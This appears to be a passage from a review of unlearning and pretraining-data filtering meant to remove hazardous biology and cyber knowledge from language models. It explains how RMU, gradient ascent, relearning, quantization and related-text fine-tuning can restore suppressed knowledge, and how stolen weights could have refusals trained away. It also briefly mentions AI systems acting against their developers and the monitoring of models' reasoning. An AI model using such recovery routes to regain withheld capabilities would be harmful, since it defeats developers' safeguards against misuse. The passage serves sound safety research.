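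Experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise, but rarely by subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether a single neuron could signal a concept, such as a part of speech or a type of code. Across 12 models, neurons inside experts did this more cleanly than neurons in dense models, and models that used a smaller share of their experts per token had the cleanest neurons. The researchers then had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text that activated them most. The typical expert performed a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They found few experts for broad fields like biology, though one dealt mostly with legal and patent documents and another with the administrative geography of Iran.

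Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found even less division by subject. They sorted the questions in MMLU into nine fields and recorded which experts three models used. In the layers they describe in detail, between two and five experts received up to 70.5% of the router's total weight, and these were largely the same experts in every field. Switching off this "standing committee" in a single layer of one model cut the model's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Specialist terms went to a shifting set of other experts. The method probably exaggerates the sharing, because by default it recorded the router's choices at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions look much alike whatever their subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare switching off the committee with switching off other experts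 that were used as heavily.

For individual facts, the findings conflict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B, with a dense model from the same laboratory, OLMo-7B. They tested both on 906 simple associations, such as countries and their capitals, and then switched off the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. The dense model's score fell by 96%, and the mixture-of-experts model's fell by 35%. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models spread their knowledge more widely, which would make any given fact harder to remove.

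This comparison has weaknesses. OLMoE trained on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics, and Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge the difference in content as a possible confounder. The 96% fall might also mean that the dense model had stopped working altogether, in which case the deleted neurons may have had little to do with facts in particular.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, got a more encouraging result by looking for one fact at a time. They asked two models obscure questions in up to 42 languages. A model often answered the same question correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, so they looked for experts that the router favoured when the answer was right. They excluded experts that were active on many different questions. For each question, they then switched off the experts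 they had found and asked it again. On average, they switched off 20 of 5,760 experts in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Switching off the experts for a question made GLM-4.5-Air get 48% of its previously correct answers wrong, and Qwen3-30B-A3B 35.5%. Switching off the experts for a different question made only about 7% of these answers wrong, so the effect was fairly specific to the fact. Most of the experts for a given fact were unique to it, and they were scattered across the layers.

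Even so, more than half of the correct answers survived. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. After the intervention, the models also sometimes correctly answered questions they had previously got wrong, which suggests that they could retrieve a fact in more than one way. The method worked noticeably less well for facts that a model got right in over 80% of the languages, and it can't be used for facts that a model gets right in every language. Developers would worry most about dangerous facts that a model can state reliably, and these may be the hardest to remove this way.

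Much of the disagreement about specialisation by subject disappears when researchers look at neurons within experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed on different kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two separate samples of the same kind of text and by 15% to 24% between different kinds, compared with about 6% for sets chosen at random. So the models did have neurons that specialised by subject, but these were spread over experts that also served other subjects. A smaller, preliminary analysis of two other models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also suggests that features are unevenly distributed among experts, though each expert represents several.

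Deleting whole experts is therefore a crude way to remove a subject. Deleting neurons may be better, but the separation is incomplete even at that level. On average, only 28% to 40% of the top neurons for one kind of text were top neurons for that kind alone. Zhou and colleagues also found that the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing in the same field overlapped by only about 35%, roughly half the overlap between two samples in the same format. A developer who used multiple-choice questions to decide which neurons to delete might therefore leave much of what the model needs to explain the same material in open-ended writing.

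Zhou and colleagues also tracked the ranking of neurons through training in three families of models. The ranking kept changing between successive saved versions during pretraining but hardly changed during fine-tuning, when correlations between versions were above 0.99. This fits the evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the organisation of that knowledge largely unchanged.

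### Why facts look more separable than skills

These findings support removing hazardous facts more than removing hazardous skills. The name of a strain resembles the facts about chief executives that OLMo-2 7B lost, or the trivia that depended on about 20 experts. Troubleshooting an experiment is more like logical reasoning and open-book question answering, which barely declined when Merullo and colleagues deleted the flat directions. A model that has lost its dangerous facts may therefore still reason well about a document that a user pastes into the prompt.

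Arithmetic is an exception because it is a skill, yet it suffered more than recall of facts. The important distinction may be whether an ability relies on machinery that the model uses for little else, which is more often true of recalling facts than of skills. Some hazardous skills could be like arithmetic, but finding out would require tests on those skills or close stand-ins.

Deleting flat directions removes rare knowledge of every kind, so it is not selective enough even for facts. The German experiment came closer to removing only its target, but it used a tiny model, and German is much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous virology is from the virology in a medical textbook.

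## The case that dangerous knowledge cannot be separated from ordinary skill

Researchers who doubt that a developer can cut hazardous knowledge out of a model often call it entangled with ordinary science. They can mean three different things by this:

- **Shared weights:** the same weights serve harmful and harmless uses.
- **Shared texts:** the same training texts teach both.
- **Reconstruction:** the dangerous part follows from harmless parts, so a model with good general reasoning can work it out again.

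Vaccine research and defensive security illustrate all three. A vaccine researcher and an attacker both need to understand how viruses cause disease, so a model probably uses much of the same machinery to answer either one. A single paper may describe both the disease and the defence against it. A model that had read only censored papers might still fill some of the gaps from its general knowledge of biology. In security, defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, textbooks explain attacks to explain defences, and a good programmer can often guess what was broken from a description of the repair.

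Fixing one kind of entanglement may do nothing about the others. If a developer trained a model to store virology in a separate set of weights and then deleted those weights, the model could still reason about viruses from what it knew about cells.

### Shared weights

A model's activations give some idea of how much its processing of dangerous and ordinary questions overlaps. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) recorded activations just before a model with 14 billion weights answered questions from WMDP's biology section and from the ordinary virology section of MMLU. They then reduced the activations to the two dimensions that varied most. Of the ordinary virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP questions. The activations for the two sets still differed on average, since the main dimension ran almost exactly from the typical virology question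 to the typical WMDP question. The two-dimensional view may also exaggerate the overlap, because questions that look close together in it can be far apart in the other 5,118 dimensions.

This kind of overlap also depends on how the model is trained. When Anthropic and its collaborators confined virology knowledge to a removable module from the start of training, deleting the module did not degrade general performance, at least as measured by text prediction.

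A harder test is whether a developer can remove the harmful use of a concept and keep the harmless use. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless question about the same concept. WMDP and MMLU don't have such pairs, so they don't test this directly. The pairs cover 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and disinformation. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Another language model rated how harmful the answers to the harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to the harmless ones were. The separation score is helpfulness minus harmfulness.

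The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. RMU, which the WMDP team released with its benchmark, disrupts the model's activations on the forget set.

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
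| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half, plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent stopped the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. RMU had the best separation of the four unlearning methods on this model, but only half that of a model never trained on the harmful half. That model was also the most helpful, so learning the harmless uses of these concepts did not require learning the harmful ones. The difficulty was in removing one after a model had learned both.

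Larger models did better, with separation after RMU rising from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 across Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. Separation also rose with size in the original models, from 0.22 to 0.38, so part of the gain may have little to do with unlearning.

Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method, so entanglement does not seem to be a fixed property of a subject. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama.

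Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism, so their results concern moderate harms like fraud. GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so the tested models may have told them apart partly by style. That would make separation look easier than it is. The scores also measure behaviour, so a low harmfulness score doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

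### Shared texts

How a text presents facts can affect how hard they are to remove from a model later. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught open models facts about invented people, varying only the wording. In one version, each fact had its own short texts, such as a sentence naming someone's father. In another, each paragraph combined several facts about a person, as a biography would. They then used two standard methods to remove some of the facts and keep the rest.

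Their score compares how quickly a model loses the facts it should forget with how quickly it loses the ones it should keep. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, so the method isn't selective at all. When each fact had its own texts, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When paragraphs mixed the facts, scores were close to 0.5 in all but one combination of model, method and dataset. The facts were identical in both versions, so the difference came from how the texts grouped them.

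Unlearning worked better when the developer wanted to remove everything in a paragraph, or when each fact in the paragraph had its own sentence. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model links the facts it learns from an interwoven paragraph, perhaps by attaching them all to the person's name, so that changing one disturbs the others.

This is discouraging for scientific text, in which a sensitive detail may share a sentence with a standard method. Another result is more hopeful. A fact was harder to remove if the training data had expressed it in three different wordings, and easier to remove if the facts to be kept had appeared in three wordings. Rare hazardous details probably appear in few wordings, while the basic biology around them appears in many. Real training data may therefore make removal easier through this difference in wordings but harder through the mixing of sensitive details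 with standard methods, and the experiment doesn't show which would matter more.

The models learned these facts in fine-tuning, and what a model learned in pretraining may be harder to remove. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post about unlearning experiments, reports that unlearning removed invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning but failed on three sets of facts learned in pretraining.

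Of the three kinds of entanglement, shared texts are probably the easiest for a developer to address, because the developer controls the training data. The developer could put sensitive material in separate passages or filter out parts of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes the second approach and finds that it works better as models grow. Both approaches require the developer to know before training what it will want to remove.

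### Rebuilding knowledge from harmless parts

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Ruth is Tom's grandmother. If the model still knows that Ruth is Ann's mother and that Ann is Tom's mother, it can work the answer out. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. Let K be the set of facts that a model knew, U the set that an unlearning method removed, and R a set of rules of deduction. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

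k cannot be deduced from K \ U using the rules in R

where K \ U is the set of facts that remain. If the method removed k but the model can still deduce it, the unlearning was superficial.

To deeply unlearn the fact about Ruth, the developer must also remove at least one of the two facts about mothers, even though both are harmless. If the model could deduce the target fact in several ways, the developer would have to block each one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the problem as tracing a fact back to the premises that support it and choosing which to remove. It also points out that widely used unlearning benchmarks don't test whether a model can deduce the target fact from related knowledge.

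Many of the premises behind hazardous knowledge would presumably be ordinary facts about biology or computing, each of which also supports much useful knowledge. But deduction is rarely as exact in laboratory science as it is in a family tree, just as a baker who knows every relevant principle still can't deduce how long to leave her dough.

Models can also combine hints that never appear together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer censored knowledge from indirect evidence scattered across its training documents. In one task, the model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. In another, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. These tasks are much simpler than reconstructing a scientific procedure, but they show that removing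 every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not stop a model from learning it.

A reader made a more general argument in reply to a 2025 post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a page of short notes on the forum LessWrong. O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, had summarized its finding that filtering could keep biological knowledge out of a model. The reader argued that a filter removes explicit knowledge, but the model can rebuild it using the same circuits that make it useful for other scientific problems. To prevent this, the reader said, a developer would have to remove all of physics and chemistry or weaken the model's general ability to reason.

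The claim about circuits is a prediction, and the reply offered no experiment to support it. It does fit the finding that small networks could learn a composite puzzle only by way of simpler ones. *CiPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Older unlearning methods let supposedly forgotten information leak into those steps and tended to damage basic reasoning severely. We would expect such damage if the knowledge and reasoning ability were entangled, but crude methods could also cause it if they were separable. *CiPO* proposes teaching the model a different line of reasoning, on the view that much of the damage can be avoided.

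### How far reasoning can replace recall

The main reply to the reconstruction argument is that working something out is much harder than remembering it. A chemist who had never heard of bread might deduce that gas would make dough lighter, but would fail many times before baking a good loaf, because the practical details come from trying things. Similarly, a model without hazardous knowledge might know the principles but be little help to someone who wanted to apply them.

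*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* distinguishes information that is very hard to rediscover from scratch from information that an AI could probably rediscover with enough thinking time. The post is mainly about AI systems that act against their developers, but the distinction also applies to misuse. It argues that removing the second kind is still worthwhile if the developer monitors the model's written reasoning, because the model would have to rediscover the information there. According to the post, the range of abilities that developers can't usefully remove is likely to grow as AI improves, and removal is unlikely to work against radically superintelligent systems.

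This reply may be weaker in late 2026, because a model that can run experiments can find out some of what it was never taught. The reader who made the reconstruction argument conceded in 2025 that language models had been pretty bad at innovation-like tasks, but that concession is out of date. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that a fleet of Claude agents was automating his experiments around the clock, and that they helped him enormously even though he can write the code himself.

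The reply is now weakest in fields where an agent can check its own guesses, and software is the clearest case. An agent can write a program, run it, see what went wrong and try again many times in an hour, so gaps in its knowledge of computer security may not last long. In biology, an agent can reason about what to try, but finding out whether it works often takes a physical experiment that lasts days and requires equipment and practical skill. Removing knowledge should therefore delay a capable model more in biology than in security.

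Even there, the advantage is smaller than it would be if practical detail could be learned only through hands-on experience. The success of o3 at troubleshooting virology protocols suggests that models can learn much of this detail from text. A developer might remove that text from the training data, but a model connected to the internet could still find some of it.

Slower reconstruction is more useful as a safeguard when a company hosts the model, because the company can watch for long chains of suspicious reasoning. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces no such monitoring, so the extra reasoning only takes more time and computing power.

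### Models that can look things up

A model that can search can look up missing knowledge instead of deriving it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Filtering out only very specific information had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities in these fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought that doing better would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would greatly hinder beneficial research.

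Wei expected the problem to grow as models did their own research with tools and relied less on what they had learned in training. Anthropic also tried to filter "this kind of data", apparently meaning what models find with tools, and concluded that filtering did not give enough assurance against misuse. It preferred classifiers, which it could update as new attacks appeared. Wei accepted that the balance might differ for subjects with little dual-use content.

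The post gave no figures, and O'Brien asked in reply how rigorous the filter was and how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of neighbouring knowledge. He asked whether Anthropic had replaced the documents it removed with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, adding extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or were agent tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

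Anthropic's published work had been more encouraging. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its beneficial capabilities. The two accounts may be compatible, because a one-third reduction is a real effect but could still leave a strong model able to help an attacker.

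Another reader of the exchange took Wei's point further, arguing that even a perfect filter would leave the knowledge available through web searches, so a developer would still need to train the model not to use it or monitor what the model did. The reader asked what filtering would add to those safeguards. It would add a second layer of protection if they failed, and a model that has to search for dangerous material gives a monitor more to notice. The objection hardly applies to open-weight models, because they have no reliable monitors.

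O'Brien has since moved closer to Wei on how long filtering will last. In autumn 2026, he wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". A footnote in the 2025 paper had argued that a model with a search tool would add little for an attacker, who could search without it. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the chatbots of that summer. An agent that finds material, reads it and acts on it helps even people who could have found it themselves. He wants developers of open-weight models to prevent the models from reasoning about dangerous material in the prompt as well as from learning it in training, but he says the science for this does not yet exist.

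Settling the matter would require comparing a filtered and an unfiltered frontier model with the same tools on the same long tasks, and neither man published such a comparison. The most detailed public results on filtering come from models with about 7 billion weights answering multiple-choice questions. We can infer little from them about what a much stronger agent could look up and piece together.

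### Keeping the knowledge and controlling access to it

If hazardous knowledge is entangled with ordinary skill, a developer could leave it in the model and try to control when the model uses it. Lee, Han and Yun argue for this approach, which they call "conditioning, not suppression". They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it retains the knowledge it has to withhold.

Their method, Token Inoculation, uses a special marker that has no meaning at first. They continued a model's pretraining on biology text, putting the marker in front of sentences they scored as hazardous. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions drawn from the same material, teaching it to give the hazardous answer when the marker was present and to refuse otherwise. The company that hosts the model never supplies the marker to public users, so they should get the refusal. In tests, refusals became slightly more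 common when users typed the marker themselves.

Token Inoculation did well on WMDP. It cut the 14-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. The model's average on a selection of MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9%, but it also cut the MMLU average to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions. RMU came closer to Token Inoculation, with 22.9% on WMDP and 72.7% on MMLU.

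Token Inoculation differed more clearly from unlearning when the model had to write its own answers. The RMU model almost never refused and mostly gave wrong answers. A wrong answer can still contain usable details, and at least one of three language-model judges found such details in 13.8% of the RMU model's responses to WMDP questions, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model.

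To test whether knowledge improves refusals, Lee and colleagues taught models hazardous answers and varied the share that were correct. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing WMDP questions while still answering ordinary virology questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs). This counts against removal, because it suggests that removing knowledge from a model can make its remaining safeguards less precise.

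Token Inoculation did not make refusals precise enough for a vaccine laboratory, though. When the questions had no answer options, the model refused 30.1% of the ordinary virology questions, compared with 48.2% after ordinary refusal training and none for the original model. The method also requires the developer to train the model on the answers it should withhold. This is safe enough in research, which uses WMDP's stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. For real weapons knowledge, the developer would have to assemble a collection of dangerous answers and protect it.

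The main drawback is that the knowledge stays in the weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps control of the weights and that an attacker sees only the model's output. Someone who stole the weights could try to train away the refusals. Lee and colleagues say an open release would need further defences that act on the weights.

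## Unlearning after training and the test of relearning

Standard unlearning methods make models fail tests such as WMDP. But when researchers retrain these models on some of the knowledge they were meant to unlearn, the models usually recover much of the rest too, which suggests that most of it remained in the weights.

### Running training backwards

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. To make a model forget why dough rises, it would lower the probability of "yeast" after "The dough rose because of the", perhaps from 0.5 to 0.02.

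It is hard to know when to stop, because the loss has no upper limit. Cutting the probability further, from 0.02 to 0.0002, barely changes what the model writes, but it raises the loss by 4.6, more than the first cut did (3.2). The method therefore keeps making large changes to the weights after the answer has effectively disappeared. It also treats every token in the forget set alike. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, that this needlessly damages the model's handling of words that carry none of the target knowledge, such as "because" and "of".

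Most versions therefore add a term for the retain set and minimise

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ sets how much the retain term counts. In the version called gradient difference, the retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Another version penalises the model if its next-token probabilities on the retain set move away from the original model's. The extra term matters a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a benchmark on which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness, while gradient ascent with a retain term cost it 18%.

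Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, deals with the missing limit directly. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. For each text, NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Gradient ascent pushes the log-probability of the text down with constant force, and NPO's push is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as strong. The two are equal at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, NPO's push has shrunk to about 2% of its original strength by the time the text is a hundred times less likely.

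### Scrambling the activations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations partway through the network instead of on the model's output. Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and train another copy to minimise

L = L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget = average over forget texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

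Here n is the number of tokens in a text, M(t) is the list of activations at token t in one chosen layer of the model being changed, and M₀(t) is the corresponding list in the frozen copy. The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance between two lists.

In the forget term, u is a random direction, fixed during training, and c sets how far along it the activations should go. The term reaches zero only if every token in a virology paper produces the same activations, c·u. Later layers would then receive nothing that distinguishes one virus from another. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked by making the activations abnormally large, which later layers process poorly.

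The retain term, weighted by α, penalises any change to the activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles for this text. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar text tended to restore the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

The table gives RMU's results on three open models, as percentages of questions answered correctly before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

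| Model | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

WMDP scores fell most of the way to chance, while overall MMLU scores fell by at most two points. But two of the models also lost essentially all of their ordinary knowledge of virology, which isn't visible in the MMLU average. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, whose Wikipedia articles on general subjects gave the method no way to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

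### Suppression and removal

A low score on WMDP could mean that the knowledge has been removed and cannot be recovered, or that it has been suppressed and is still in the weights but does not show in the model's answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn removal into an exact condition. They take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the model's weights after training, and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

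I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Imagine a second world in which the organisation was founded in 1949 and every training text gives that year. A developer who trained a model and then unlearned the date in each world should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation. If the weights differed in any predictable way, they would still contain the date, even if neither model ever stated it.

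Researchers could best estimate how a model would behave if it had never seen the forget set by retraining it from scratch without that data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

Li and colleagues thought at first that RMU passed such tests. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for prompts to extract an answer also failed, although they tried it on only one question from each field. But they conceded that RMU changes only three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered.

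A probe's failure to find knowledge in a model is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger note that people have extracted knowledge from RMU models with hand-written prompts, even though probes on the same kind of model find little. Recovery after fine-tuning on the forget set is also ambiguous, because that set contains the knowledge being tested. The model may have recovered what it knew, or it may have learned the material again.

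### Training on some facts and testing on others

Relearning is further training that brings back knowledge an unlearned model had lost. A relearning test has to distinguish recovering old knowledge from learning it anew. *BLADE* (2026) reports that the unlearning achieved by both its own method and a strong rival weakened after fine-tuning on the forget set. But any model would learn some of that material from the fine-tuning, so the result can't show how much knowledge was still in the weights beforehand.

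Deeb and Roger solved this by splitting the facts to be unlearned into two groups, T and V. They made a model unlearn both, then trained it on T and tested it on V. The facts had to be independent, so that knowing those in T would not help in guessing those in V. For instance, knowing when one village bakery opened doesn't reveal when a bakery in another country did.

If unlearning had erased all the facts, training on T would restore only the facts in T. If it had only taught the model to answer questions of this kind badly, training on T would undo that habit, and the facts in V would reappear as well. Since T doesn't contain the facts in V, they must still have been in the weights.

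Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model, and tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%. They used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for testing, because a method that only stops a model from answering in one format has not removed the fact. In every dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

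| Facts to be forgotten | When the model learned them | Recovery rate on V |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% for every method |
| MMLU questions, grouped into fields with little overlap | Pretraining | At least 88% for every method |
| WMDP questions, without near-duplicates and tests of skill | Pretraining | At least 88% for every method |
| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two |

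Stronger unlearning still left knowledge of historical dates in the model. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, making the model almost useless, retraining recovered much of the knowledge of the dates. Deeb and Roger also retrained the unlearned Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had released, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

### How much came back

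The recovery rate in the table is

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

Suppose a model answers 65% of a set of four-option questions correctly before unlearning, 27% after unlearning and 57% after relearning. Guessing gives 25%, so the scores above chance are 40, 2 and 32 points. Unlearning lowered the score by 38 of the 40 points, or 95%, but relearning brought it back to 32, or 80% of the original. A developer who didn't test relearning would report almost complete success, even though someone able to retrain the model could recover most of the knowledge.

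If the original model still scored 65% after the same training, the recovery rate would be 57 ÷ 65, or 88%. This is higher than 80% because the rate doesn't subtract guessing. A model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 65, or 38%. The 88% that Deeb and Roger report therefore overstates the share of knowledge that survived, though the share is still large in this example. Subtracting guessing also makes the result for birth years more favorable to unlearning. A rate under 35% means the model answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly, so with two of the methods it recovered little or nothing.

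Sampling error can't explain results this large. Deeb and Roger estimate the uncertainty in their accuracies at no more than about 5.5 percentage points, and the rise in the example is 30 points.

### Whether the model is learning afresh

The inference fails if training on T can teach a model the answers in V. To check for this, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on the invented people's birth years, trained it on those in T and tested it on those in V. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

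They also checked whether the test would detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning cut accuracy on the unlearned birth years to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

The check on new learning covers only the birth years, where two of the three unlearning methods withstood relearning. A similar check on historical dates would need a model that had never read any history. RMU's result on the birth years is the study's clearest evidence of suppression, because recovery was high and the model could not have worked out the answers from the other birth years.

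Relearning tests are harder to interpret on other datasets. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors. They took a model released before TOFU existed, fine-tuned it on some of the questions in multiple-choice form, and tested it on others. Its accuracy improved significantly, although its original training data could not have included these authors. The questions must contain patterns that help a model pick the right option, so some of what looks like recovery on TOFU may be new learning.

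Feng and colleagues also found that relearning usually needed fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who used a different format might conclude that knowledge was gone when it was only harder to recover. Feng and colleagues argue that current tests can overstate or understate the success of unlearning, and that a good test should add as little new information to the model as possible.

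### A reference that never saw the data

Image classifiers, unlike large language models, are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare a network that has unlearned some data with one that never saw it. In a 2025 conference paper, *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained a network to sort 50,000 small pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes. They then used a range of methods to make it unlearn 500 of the aeroplane pictures. One of these methods disrupts activations, as RMU does. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch without those 500 pictures.

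The experiment used atypical pictures, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A typical picture of an aeroplane would be uninformative, because a network would recognise it without ever having seen it. Atypical pictures are a reasonable analogue of rare knowledge, since a network has to memorise them individually.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, close to the reference network's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both the unlearned networks and the reference network on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% with several of the unlearning methods, but stayed at about 50% for the reference network. If the retain set had been teaching the networks to recognise the forgotten pictures, the reference network should have improved as well.

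The result held for other image datasets, for a larger network, and when the forgotten images came from all ten classes. The effect was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new images of the same kind, so data the network had already trained on seems to help restore what it had learned. Networks whose weights had changed little during unlearning were generally the easiest to restore.

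This is strong evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge dormant in a network. It doesn't show how much knowledge a language model retains, because recognising an individual picture is much simpler than knowing a field. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a related comparison in a language model, using TOFU. When fine-tuned on the forget set, models that had unlearned it by gradient ascent or NPO recovered it rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining without the data. Fine-tuning taught all the models the answers, so the evidence of retained knowledge is the difference between them. For real biology, models trained on filtered text can serve as a similar baseline.

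### Recovery without the missing facts

Models are often compressed by rounding their weights to a lower precision, which makes them cheaper to run but can't teach them anything. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that, at full precision, unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and after compression to four bits per weight they retained 83%. They think unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often gave them the same values as the original model's. Compression did not restore knowledge of the forgotten pictures in the image classifiers, so whether it restores knowledge may depend on the type or size of the model.

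*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that training on public text only loosely related to the unlearned subject could also restore knowledge, including knowledge that WMDP covers. The text contained no direct answers to the test questions.

These results and the image study make it unlikely that new learning explains most of the recovery. New learning may still inflate the figures on particular datasets, and TOFU is the clearest example.

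### What unlearning changes inside the model

Studies of model internals help explain why the knowledge comes back. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment with three kinds of questions about invented authors: those the model was supposed to forget, those it should still answer, and those it had never seen. Before unlearning, all three produced similar activations. Afterward, the forgotten questions formed a separate cluster, while the other two kinds stayed close together.

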